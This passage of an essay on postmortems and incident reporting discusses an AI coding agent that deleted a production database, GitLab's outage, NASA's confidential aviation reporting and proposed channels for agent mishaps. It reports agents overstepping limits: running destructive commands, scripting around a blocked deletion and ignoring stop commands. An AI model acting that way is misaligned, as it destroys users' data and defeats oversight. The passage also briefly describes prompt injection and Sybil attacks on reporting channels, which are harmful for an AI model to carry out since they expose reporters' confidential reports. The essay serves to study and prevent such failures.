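Her best evidence comes from separating the errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance, for errors that also appeared in the charts. If good managers caused errors, the errors in the charts should have followed a similar pattern. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by openness, and that ranking largely matched the error rates. In the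 most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

Edmondson's sample of eight units is small, and she acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. A more direct sign of the effect of punishment comes from aviation, where Dekker cites a report that incident reporting fell by 50 per cent after prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near miss. This is a single before-and-after figure, but the drop is large and consistent with his argument.

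A promise not to punish people removes only some of their reasons for staying silent about mistakes. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson mentions shame and the pressure to look good, be accepted or get promoted. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* adds that health workers also don't report errors when they doubt that a report will change anything. A company that never punishes anyone but doesn't carry out its corrective actions will probably stop hearing about mistakes.

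There is much less evidence that postmortems prevent repeat failures. Google credits its postmortem culture with reducing outages but gives no figures, and a company that invests in postmortems is probably also improving its systems in other ways. Dekker and colleagues reported in 2022 that a version of just culture focused on repairing harm improved the quality of recommendations after incidents. But a good recommendation prevents a repeat only if someone carries it out and it works. A proper test would compare similar teams with and without postmortems and count how often the same failures recurred.

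### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev's March 2026 write-up, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, contains much of what a postmortem needs. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers data engineering courses. On 26 February he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, and its "destroy" command removes everything recorded there.

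Google's rules would call for a postmortem because the platform lost its data, even if only for a day. The timeline begins at about 10 pm, when Grigorev started the deployment from a new laptop. The state file was still on his old laptop, so Terraform had no record of the existing system and began building it again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.

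While it did so, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then proposed using "destroy" as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. By about 11 pm, the command had removed the platform's servers, network and database, along with 2.5 years of students' work, and the automatic backups were gone too.

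Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. Amazon's staff found a backup that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

What Grigorev knew at each point explains a good deal. He had assumed that the state file was stored online, he didn't notice the agent unpacking the archive, and he believed that Terraform's list contained only duplicates. On those assumptions, "destroy" was a sensible way to finish the job. The contributing causes lie in several places:

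| Where | Contributing cause | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It unpacked the live system's state file over the current one, then proposed a command that removes everything listed | Nothing Grigorev could do; only Anthropic can change the model |
| Tool | Terraform acted on whatever state file it found, and the right one was on another laptop | He moved the state file to shared online storage |
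| Permissions | The agent could delete the live system | He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, with deletion protection on |
| Backups | Deleting the database also deleted its automatic backups, and he had never fully tested a restore | He keeps independent copies and tests a restore every night |
| Person | He forgot to move the state file, combined two projects to save perhaps $5–10 a month, and let "destroy" run | He put the new project in a separate Terraform setup |

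The model's role was mixed. Grigorev had rejected its advice to keep the two projects separate. If he had followed it, the deletion would probably not have reached the course platform. Under the three-way test, leaving the state file behind was human error. Combining the projects and delegating destructive commands look like at-risk behaviour, because he thought the danger was small. Nothing in his account suggests recklessness.

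Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault. If he had stopped there, readers would have had only a first story and could have done little except resolve to be more careful than he was. But he also described his fixes, most of which protect against mistakes by a person or an agent. One reader mocked him for blogging about the incident, and another asked for more honest accounts of failure.

Most retellings kept only one of the causes. Fortune (2026) named a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause, and Tom's Hardware presented the incident as a case of improper supervision. Someone who read only Fortune's version might move a state file to safer storage but still have backups that are deleted along with the database. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) states that Grigorev lost the data but does not mention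 that it was recovered.

In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview with Rootly, which sells incident management software, Grigorev said the agent had been running in a mode that skips permission requests. He also said he had told it not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. His write-up includes neither detail, but a reviewer might have asked about them, and both matter to anyone who uses the same agent. Still, an approval request might not have helped, because he saw the proposal to run "destroy" and agreed with it.

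### What changes when the actor is an agent

A postmortem normally depends on interviewing the person who took the action. An agent will also answer questions, but its account is unreliable evidence of why it acted. The trace can establish three of the five things on Allspaw's list: what the agent did, what results it received, and in what order. Investigators must infer the other two, its expectations and assumptions, even when the trace includes written reasoning, because a model's described reasoning can differ from its true reasoning, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues note.

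For other questions, the trace is often better evidence than testimony. In his write-up, Grigorev says the agent proposed "destroy" because it would be "cleaner and simpler", while in the interview he says it complained that deleting things one by one was "boring". The trace would show what the agent wrote, whether his instruction to leave production alone was still in its context, and whether it had read anything that showed the archive belonged to the live system.

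A team therefore has to save the trace before anything overwrites it, along with the model version, the permission settings and the files the agent was working on. It still has to interview the people involved, because the trace doesn't record that Grigorev thought the cleanup had finished when he mentioned the archive.

Reproducing the failure is also harder. With ordinary software, an engineer can often trigger a bug again by repeating the same steps. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may lead to a different action. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent runs is

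1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent fails in 5 per cent of runs, an engineer who reruns the task ten times has only a 40 per cent chance of seeing the failure, and needs 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a repair has brought the failure rate below 1 per cent, the engineer needs about 300 runs without a failure. A team that reruns the task twice and sees nothing wrong has learned very little, and if the vendor has updated the model in the meantime, the team may be testing a different model.

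The company that made the model also usually takes no part in the postmortem. A team can assign its own engineers to restrict credentials or test backups, but it can't give Anthropic or OpenAI a corrective action with a deadline. Postmortems of agent mishaps will therefore tend to focus on permissions and backups. This focus is mostly good, since those fixes work whatever the model does, but a fault in the model may go unreported and affect thousands of other customers. Some AI labs publish their own incident reports, but they can't learn from a postmortem that a customer keeps private.

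Ulveon (2026), who works in site reliability, thinks agents change little. *Why did AI destroy my production database?* blames database deletions by agents on credentials, access to production and too few limits on the damage one actor can do. On this view, a company should prepare for a bad command the same way whether it comes from an employee, an intruder or an agent.

This is right about what would have saved most of the databases, but agents need some different safeguards. Grigorev told Rootly about a post in which OpenAI's Codex agent got around a blocked deletion command by writing a short program to do the deletion. Most employees would stop and ask if they hit such a block. Coaching, the usual response to a risky habit, also works poorly on an agent because it may lose a new instruction at the next context compaction. Cutting off the agent's access to production works even if the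 instruction is lost.

### GitLab's public recovery

Publishing a postmortem raises difficulties that an internal one avoids. An outage at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, is a good test of them, although it happened before AI agents were in use. GitLab lost part of its main database on 31 January 2017 and carried out the recovery in public.

According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer was trying to restart data copying from the primary database server to a secondary one. He wiped the primary's data folder, thinking it was the secondary's. He noticed within a second or two, but by then only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB was left, according to GitLab's first notice (GitLab, 2017).

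The regular backups turned out not to exist. The backup program was an older version than the database, so it failed each time it ran. The emails that should have warned staff were rejected by the receiving mail server. GitLab recovered from a copy about six hours old, which the same engineer happened to have made for a different task. The company still lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

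During the outage, GitLab tweeted, "We accidentally deleted production data and might have to restore from backup" (InfoQ, *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com*, 2017). The tweet linked to the staff's working notes, and about 5,000 people at a time watched the recovery on YouTube. GitLab published the full postmortem ten days after the outage.

Critics say blameless postmortems let careless people off. Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* argues that "fault isn't a four letter word", and Healthcare Risk Management's *'Just culture' model called better, allows discipline for reckless behavior* (2006) warned that a no-punishment approach can hamper efforts to reduce errors. Dekker, quoted in *Building a Just Culture*, accepts that blaming only the system can look like a "cop-out", since people doing risky work almost always have some discretion. Like Allspaw, he proposes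 holding people accountable for helping to fix the problem. Just culture also leaves room to discipline the few who are reckless.

Punishing the engineer at GitLab would have achieved little. He made a mistake late in a long evening, and a copy he had made earlier saved most of the data. In its postmortem, GitLab asked why nobody had tested the backups and found that nobody was responsible for doing so. That is a management failure, and it gives critics a stronger objection than their usual one, because finding that nobody was responsible can protect the managers who should have assigned someone. GitLab's chief executive apologised personally, and the company's list of 15 actions included assigning an owner for the safety of the data.

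The second objection is that a published postmortem can be marketing. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* presents the practice as part of the company's public account of its progress, and Grigorev's write-up appeared in a newsletter that went on to promote his courses and workshops. Such writers have a reason to leave out anything that would put customers off, but readers can check whether a postmortem includes unflattering details that others can use. GitLab described an empty backup folder and numbered most of its corrective actions so that people could follow them up, details an advertisement wouldn't normally include.

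Openness also brought in outside experts, who are usually missing from a review of an agent mishap. On 1 February, specialists in PostgreSQL, GitLab's database software, replied in EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017) that the delay in copying data was sometimes normal and that a recently fixed bug might have contributed. GitLab received this advice before it finished its postmortem. A user who publishes an agent's trace could get similar help from the model's maker, if somebody there reads it and is free to answer.

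The hardest objection to answer is that people will write less candid postmortems if they know the public will read them. The GitLab engineer had put his own name in the working notes and didn't mind that it became public. The company still decided to remove names in future, because other engineers might mind. Increment, a software magazine, reported that GitLab also began instructing staff to livestream every high-severity outage.

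GitLab was still publishing its failures more than three years later. *Increased backend errors* (2020) is a public record of an outage, with a timeline and a cause. Its template includes an instruction to mark incidents confidential if they involve sensitive data or security. The records show that a company can keep disclosing failures after a humiliating one, but not what engineers chose to leave out.

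They also show why it is hard to tell whether postmortems prevent repeats. Heavy database load took the site down in November 2016, according to GitLab's *Database Outage on 2016/11/28 when project_authorizations had too much bloat* (2016). Heavy load also helped set off the January 2017 disaster and caused the 69-minute outage in 2020. The load had a different cause each time, so readers could disagree about whether these were three separate failures or one failure repeated.

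GitLab was also an unusually favourable case. Its customers were mostly programmers, who could follow the technical details and had probably made similar mistakes. A company whose agent has damaged medical or financial records would have a less forgiving audience, and its traces would contain information it can't publish. It could still write a full internal postmortem and release a shorter version without names or customer data. The shorter version would be useful only if it included the agent's permissions and the safeguards that failed, but a cautious lawyer is most likely to cut those details.

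## How confidential near-miss reporting works and whether it fits agents

A company whose lawyer would cut the useful details from a public postmortem might still share them with someone who promised to publish the lesson without naming the company. People who work in American aviation have been able to report confidentially like this for fifty years through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, funds it.

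The system grew out of a near miss and the crash that followed it. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts how, in late 1974, a crew approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. Similarly, when an engineer stops an agent seconds before it deletes a database, colleagues may hear about it, but strangers who run the same agent will not.

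### One report, from filing to publication

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), the August issue of the programme's newsletter, includes a report from a private pilot flying a small plane up the California coast. The pilot called air traffic control at least four times and got no answer, so they descended to pass beneath the outer ring of Monterey's controlled airspace. They then turned to stay within gliding distance of land, which took them about half a mile into the inner zone without radio contact. They left after about a minute. Nobody was hurt, and no controller called them about it.

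Anyone who takes part in or sees an unsafe event can file a report, online or by post. The form has space to describe the event and a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA, two analysts screen each report within five working days, phone the reporter if anything is unclear, and combine reports from different people about the same event.

The analysts have at least ten years' experience as flight crew, controllers, dispatchers or mechanics, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), a presentation by the programme's director. NASA doesn't let them hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

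NASA then stamps the name strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy, so only the reporter has a document linking their name to the report. Analysts also decide case by case which identifying details to remove from the text. The Monterey report still names the place, because the poor radio reception there is part of the lesson. Another report in the same issue, about a small Cessna that came close to a Boeing 747, replaces the airport names with codes such as "ZZZ1". Finally, NASA destroys the original report.

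When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA alerts the organisation responsible. NASA can't compel organisations to act, but many do. After one alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it. Hooey describes an airport whose runway lights were dazzling landing pilots. Staff tried several settings, asked pilots for feedback and lowered the default.

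Most reports do not lead to an alert. In June 2026, NASA received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts, about one for every 340 reports. According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data, fewer than 20 per cent of reports enter the public database. A few also appear in the newsletter, which NASA says typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month.

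### What the immunity covers

The Monterey pilot had probably broken a rule by entering the zone without radio contact, and reporting it carries two kinds of legal protection. AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) calls them use immunity and transactional immunity. Use immunity means that the FAA can't use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish the pilot. But the FAA may learn of the same violation elsewhere, for instance from a radar record, and then only transactional immunity helps. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, promises no fine and no suspension of the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

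- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the proof. The FAA may still record a violation, which counts against the pilot for the next five years. Pilots can therefore file as many reports as they like but can normally escape a penalty only once in that time.

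Neither confidentiality nor the FAA's penalty waiver covers reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the reporter's name attached. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so it doesn't stop an airline from disciplining a pilot or a passenger from suing.

Even so, the waiver is a good deal for the pilot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the FAA has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the mistake on its own and that a suspension would cost the pilot $10,000 in lost pay. The waiver is then worth $1,000 on average, and filing the report takes perhaps half an hour. The waiver is an unusually direct way to raise *g*, the private gain from admitting a mistake.

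### Why people file, and what the reports can't measure

A waiver from the regulator was not enough to gain people's trust. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a history of the programme, the FAA first collected reports itself in 1975, offering a limited waiver and promising not to use the information against those who supplied it. People in aviation still had misgivings about reporting their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA asked NASA to take over. The FAA states that NASA has never had a breach of confidentiality.

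It is harder to say how much each of the other features contributes. Reporters get immunity, expert readers and visible results together, and nobody has tested a version without one of them. The closest thing to a test is NASA's railway version of the scheme. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies had joined it, and that some left because they thought it ineffective. Pilots can report to NASA without anyone's permission, but railway workers can use the scheme only if their employer has joined, so having a trusted collector does little for workers whose employers stay out.

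The programme's designers never meant it to measure how often things go wrong. Hooey quotes Charlie Billings, who helped develop it, as saying its value lies in careful study of the narratives, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events." The FAA also warns against using the reports to work out distributions or trends, because many people don't know about the system or don't bother to file. Reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, so the drop doesn't show how safe each flight was. Counts of agent failures are limited in the same way, because they also lack a denominator.

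The reports are also unchecked, as NASA's *ASRS Database Online* notes. The FAA points out that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. People reporting agent failures have an advantage here, because they can save the agent's trace, which is equivalent to the flight recorder's data, and send it with their account.

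NASA concedes that nobody can know how many crashes the system has prevented. But it can point to changes that drew on the reports, such as the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. These changes are reasonable evidence that people learned from the reports, though aviation was also becoming safer for many other reasons.

### Why hospitals collected reports and learned little

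Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation, with much worse results. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Reviewers looked for harm caused by medical care in the records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. They then asked the hospitals which of these events staff had reported.

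Staff had reported only about 14 per cent of the events. According to hospital administrators, staff had not thought of 62 per cent of all the events as something to report. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported but in this case had not. Fear of punishment therefore does not seem to have been the main reason for not reporting. Of the 40 events in the sample that reached a reporting system, 28 led to an investigation and 5 to a change of policy.

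Carl Macrae, a researcher on safety in healthcare and aviation, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals collected incident reports without doing enough of the investigation that makes collecting them worthwhile. They encouraged staff to report everything, treated a large number of reports as a success and used the totals to measure safety. Aviation's systems concentrate on events that are new, serious or surprising, and use reports to start inquiries.

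Hospital reporting lacked most of the conditions behind ASRS. Reports usually went to the employer, which could also discipline the person reporting. Nurses who reported got nothing comparable to a waived suspension, and often never heard what became of their reports. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Hospitals also lacked a shared system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, blames the lack of a common framework for fragmented and inconsistent reporting in American healthcare.

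The 62 per cent should worry anyone who wants to collect near misses from people who use agents, because confidentiality can't help if users don't recognise a near miss. An engineer who rejects an agent's proposal to delete a folder may consider that routine. A reporting channel for agent near misses would need a short list of events worth reporting, such as an agent trying something irreversible that nobody had approved, or using a credential nobody had given it.

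### The choices a designer would face

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system for general-purpose AI must make. They don't recommend any single combination. The last column of the table shows one plausible set of choices for agent mishaps.

| Choice | Main options | ASRS | A channel for agent mishaps |
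|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees or companies, to a company, regulator or other body | Mostly aviation workers, to a body that doesn't regulate them | Anyone running an agent, to a body independent of vendors and employers |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety |
| How close to harm | Hazards, near misses or actual harm | Hazards and incidents short of an accident | Near misses and minor harm |
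| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential, so that analysts can ask for the trace |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and published lessons | Alerts to vendors and published lessons |

The choice of goal limits the other design choices, because learning and accountability usually call for opposite designs. The two goals can still be combined. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the European Union's aviation rules, which require some reports and invite others, while removing identities and applying just culture.

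Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's model will transfer to AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Harm from general-purpose AI occurs in every industry, and AI workers have almost no unions like those that helped run some of the FAA's other programmes. A regulator that worked as closely with AI companies as the FAA does with airlines might also end up serving their interests.

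These objections are strong against a system that depends on developers reporting their own failures, but weaker against one that collects reports from users, who don't need a developer's consent to describe what happened on their own machines. Such a system would still need developers to respond to its alerts, but they have a commercial reason to fix faults that could drive customers away.

### Immunity when no licence is at stake

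Engineers and hobbyists need no licence to run an agent, so a regulator can't encourage them to report by promising not to suspend one. They fear dismissal, a lawsuit, an angry customer or ridicule, and a different party controls each of these. Employers could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest report, as many already do for internal postmortems. Legislators could stop courts from using the reports as evidence, which would give people who report something like the FAA's use immunity. No one can promise to prevent ridicule, but removing names from the reports avoids most of it.

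Legal protection also affects what evidence exists. Wei and Heim note that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect incident reports to be used in court. After an agent mishap, a company could delete the agent's trace.

The aviation waiver doesn't cover accidents, so a new channel that copied it literally would exclude many of the best-known agent mishaps. The loss of a company's production database, for example, is closer to an accident than to a near miss. Excluding such cases may be right, because a confidential channel adds most when nobody else would hear of the event, and customers who have lost data usually find out anyway. They may also be owed an explanation under the company's own name.

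People with near misses would still need a reason to report them. The vendor could offer users who have lost data priority help with recovery in exchange for a report and a trace. Alexey Grigorev paid extra for support after an agent deleted his course platform, and Jer Crane got his data back after a very public complaint. In return for a near-miss report, an analyst could explain within a few days which setting had let the agent reach the wrong folder, saving the user an evening's work. Nobody seems to have tried either offer for agent incidents, so it is unclear how many reports they would attract.

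### Who would read the reports, and who would pay

The main expense is paying experts to read the reports. If two analysts each spent five minutes on every report that NASA received in June 2026, the first reading alone would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a month's work for a dozen full-time staff. In an older interview with InvestigateWest, a news organisation, the programme's then director complained that its funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept reaching new highs. The programme had about ten part-time experts, who fully processed only a fifth of the reports.

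A channel for agents would receive fewer reports at first, but each would take longer to analyze. If it received 1,000 a month and an analyst spent an hour on each trace, the work would occupy about six people and cost perhaps $1 million to $1.5 million a year. The AI industry can easily afford that, so independence is likely to be a bigger obstacle than cost. If one developer ran the channel alone, users would reasonably wonder whether it would publish lessons that embarrassed it. Developers could instead pay a levy to a body that hires its own analysts, much as the FAA pays NASA.

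The right analysts would be hard to find. NASA can recruit retired pilots with decades of experience, but nobody has run language-model agents for even ten years, and many of the people who know most about them work for the companies that sell them. A ban on outside jobs like NASA's would rule out most of these experts. A channel might do better to hire engineers who have run large computer systems, because so many mishaps result from problems with permissions and backups rather than with the model.

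Feedback is the easiest condition to meet for agents, because a software company can change its product overnight, faster than an airport can repaint a taxiway. OpenClaw's developers added new stop phrases about a day after Summer Yue posted about how hers had failed. A confidential alert to the vendor could work as quickly without putting anyone's name in the news. But the vendor would be under less pressure to act unless the reporting channel published the alert and the vendor's reply, as NASA does with some of its own alerts.

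### Taking the identity out of a trace

A pilot's narrative is a few hundred words long, and an expert can remove the identifying parts in minutes. But an agent's trace may contain thousands of lines of file names, emails, passwords and customer records. Software can replace each name with a consistent placeholder, so that "Maria's invoices" becomes "folder 12" throughout. This preserves the order of events, the tools the agent used and when context compaction happened.

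Placeholders hide the cause of a failure when the cause lies in the words they replace. If an agent wiped the live server because the live server's name differed by one letter from the test server's, calling them "server 1" and "server 2" would remove the explanation. An analyst would have to notice this and invent two new names that are just as easy to confuse. NASA's analysts edit case by case like this, but it would be slow on a long trace.

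Publishing a reconstruction may be a better solution. Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's inbox mishap without any of her mail, and could then measure how often the agent ignored her instruction. Analysts with a confidential trace could likewise build and publish a small test case that uses invented files to trigger the same failure. Other engineers could run it on their own agents, whereas pilots can only read a published narrative. The method works only for failures that analysts can reproduce, and reproducing rare ones can take hundreds of attempts.

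Until 1995, according to the FAA, the database did not show the make and model of the aircraft. An agent report, however, would be almost useless to other users without the model's name and version. Popular agents have so many users that including these details hardly identifies the user, but it exposes the vendor, which may then be less willing to cooperate.

Destroying the original, as NASA does, would protect reporters from hackers and courts. It would also prevent anyone from re-examining the trace if a better explanation emerged later. A reasonable compromise is to return the trace to the user, who can decide whether to keep it.

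### Reports that machines write

Agents could file reports themselves, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools for this, partly because the companies that run the models may never see the later effects of what agents do. An agent that automatically logged every blocked deletion would also catch near misses that its user failed to recognise. Failure to recognise near misses was the hospitals' largest problem. But according to the paper, a reporting system would need ways to keep out floods of spurious reports.

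Even a good filter could leave analysts reading more worthless reports than useful ones. If a channel received 1,000 useful reports and 50,000 worthless ones, and a filter kept 95 per cent of the useful reports and only 2 per cent of the rest, the analysts would receive 950 useful reports and 1,000 worthless ones.

Requiring a person to confirm each report would prevent most of the excess reports. The agent could draft the account and attach the trace, and the user would check it and add what they had wanted the agent to do. Reports that no person has checked would be more useful to the vendor, which can look for patterns in large volumes and knows how many runs there were.

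### Leaks and attacks on the channel

Pustozerova and colleagues gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents, in which somebody attacks an agent. Agent mishaps involve no attacker, but a body that holds thousands of unedited traces of them would still be an attractive target for attackers.

One danger they describe is that an attacker provokes an incident purely so that the resulting report will reveal a company's secrets. This threatens mandatory systems more than voluntary ones, where a company that suspects a trap can decline to report. Somebody could also smuggle confidential data out of a company by hiding it in a long report. If the channel uses agents to read reports, text buried in a trace could manipulate them into disclosing other people's reports. Analysts could reduce this risk by giving each agent access to only one report at a time.

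Publishing only totals doesn't fully solve the problem either. Pustozerova and colleagues warn of Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. If a channel publishes a category only once it contains ten reports, a company could file nine fake reports about a rival's product. If the category then appears, the company knows that somebody else has reported a real incident. The channel could defend against this by adding a little random noise to its totals or by verifying who its reporters are, which is another argument for confidentiality over anonymity.

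Pustozerova and colleagues suggest protecting privacy by leaving narrative text out of standard reports and using categories broad enough to hold several reports each. This conflicts with Billings's view that the narratives were the whole point. Categories can also identify people when combined. With 10 agents, 8 kinds of tool, 6 kinds of harm and 10 industries, there are 4,800 combinations. If each of 1,000 reports were equally likely to fall into any of these, about four in five would be the only report in their combination.

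Billings has the better argument if the purpose is to learn how a mishap happened. Someone who reads only "Coding agent, file deletion, retail" won't learn that the backup was stored on the same volume as the data. But his view assumes that an expert edits every published narrative, and a channel that can't afford an editor would be safer publishing only categories. Pustozerova and colleagues also suggest varying the detail according to whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court. A channel could apply this by showing analysts the trace and the public an edited account.

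### The channels that exist now

People have proposed confidential reporting of AI incidents for years. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) suggested that developers disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party, because none of them wants to be the only one to admit failures. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), Robusto urged the US Congress to create a voluntary national hub. In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues still found no dedicated, secure infrastructure for comprehensive incident reporting.

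The closest existing scheme is AI Incident Sharing, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, launched in 2024. It accepts reports through a website and shares anonymised data with a group of participating organisations. The scheme grew out of MITRE's work on attacks against AI. Pustozerova and colleagues note that its reporting format covers AI systems in general and not features specific to agents. A report about an agent that deleted the wrong folder, with no attacker involved, would fit the scheme poorly.

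Industry groups mostly serve their own members. Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchange the Linux Foundation proposed in 2026 is for organisations and focuses on security.

Governments have concentrated on compulsory reports about serious harm. Wei and Heim list requirements in China, South Korea and California, so *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) is too broad in finding that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the European Union required or even encouraged AI-specific incident reporting. California's law also creates a hotline for the public, but reports go to the state and the law concerns critical safety incidents at the most advanced developers, so the hotline is not suited to reporting smaller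 mistakes such as a forgotten backup.

| Channel | Who can report | Would it suit an individual's minor mishap? |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone, through a website | Poorly, because it focuses on attacks |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No |
| Linux Foundation's proposed exchange | Organisations | Probably not |
| California's hotline | The public | No, because it is for critical incidents |
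| A vendor's own support or feedback form | Its users | Partly; the vendor may fix the fault but seldom publishes the lesson |

Someone who has a minor mishap therefore has no obvious equivalent of NASA to report it to. The vendor's form is the most natural place to start. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81 per cent of consumers who had trouble with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10 per cent told a government agency. They also found that not all AI developers have a form for reporting harm, and that existing forms don't always record what the harm was.

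The FAA lets organisations forward copies of their internal safety reports to NASA, so employees who have already told their company don't have to write a second report. A coding tool could add a similar option to its feedback form and, with the user's consent, send a copy of the report and trace to an independent body. This would take users almost no extra effort, but the vendor would have to agree to share reports of its product's failures with outsiders, and there would have to be an independent body to receive them.

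## Incident registries and what a useful report contains

No independent body takes confidential reports of minor mishaps, so practitioners who want strangers to learn from one usually have to publish it themselves. But a post soon becomes hard to find, and a reader who does find it can't easily look up similar cases. Incident registries collect these accounts and record the same fields for each, so that people can search and compare them. Three registries cover agent mishaps: the AI Incident Database, which people edit; the OECD's monitor, which software compiles from the news; and the newer Agent Incident Registry, which covers only agents.

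### From a public account to a record in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a blog post. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, and they can attach any number of reports to it. If a second newspaper covers the same event, or a customer sues over it, editors add a report to the existing incident, so publicity alone doesn't increase the number of incidents.

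Anyone can submit a report. The form that Atherton and McGregor describe has nine fields: the source's web address, title, author, publication date and full text, the date the submitter retrieved it, whether it documents an incident or only a hazard, the number of any existing incident it belongs to, and the date of the event. A submitter can copy most of this from the source in a few minutes. No field covers the agent's model, permissions or instructions.

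An editor then decides whether the event qualifies. It must be a specific event that involves an identifiable AI system and harm or near harm that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without that system. An agent's deletion of a customer database easily qualifies. A model error confined to testing normally doesn't, so editors would probably reject a report of an agent wiping a disposable test machine. If the event qualifies, the editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, then tags the systems involved, their developers and deployers, and the people harmed.

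The AI Incident Database entry on Summer Yue's case correctly lists her as both the deployer and a harmed party, since she was running the agent that damaged her own mail. It also lists "OpenClaw users" and "Email account holders" as harmed parties. Broad tags like these help researchers find similar cases, but taken literally, they mean the agent harmed everyone who used it. The description mentions compaction and the ignored stop commands, but omits the weeks of success on a test inbox and the much larger size of the real one. Those details are probably the most likely to make another user hesitate.

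Atherton and McGregor rank the sources that can establish a new incident. Public documents such as court filings, official investigations and company disclosures come first. First-hand social media posts come fourth, for cases where the post is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. A founder who publishes a postmortem on the company's website therefore gives editors a better source than one who posts the same facts on X.

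People who don't want to publish anything can submit a case to the database only as a "variant" of a listed incident, because variants don't need a source outside the database. A variant must involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Someone whose OpenClaw agent also cleared out an inbox after losing an instruction could submit the case as a variant of Yue's, but the first person to have a new kind of mishap couldn't use this option. Organisations can also add their own side of a listed incident through a separate form, which the AI Incident Database's *Introducing AI Incident Responses* presents as a way to report on themselves.

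The AI Incident Database covers too wide a range of incidents to have many fields about agents. Its numbering had reached 1697 by September 2026, and the newest entries listed on *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* included one about a police officer who misused a licence-plate reader and another about a medical note-taking system that added false drug use to a patient's record. A field for the agent's credentials would be blank in most such records.

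### What the OECD's monitor does automatically

The OECD's monitor finds incidents through news articles and doesn't require reports from the people involved. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then adds an AI-generated summary, a reason for calling the event an incident or a hazard, and tags for the industry, the type of harm and the people affected.

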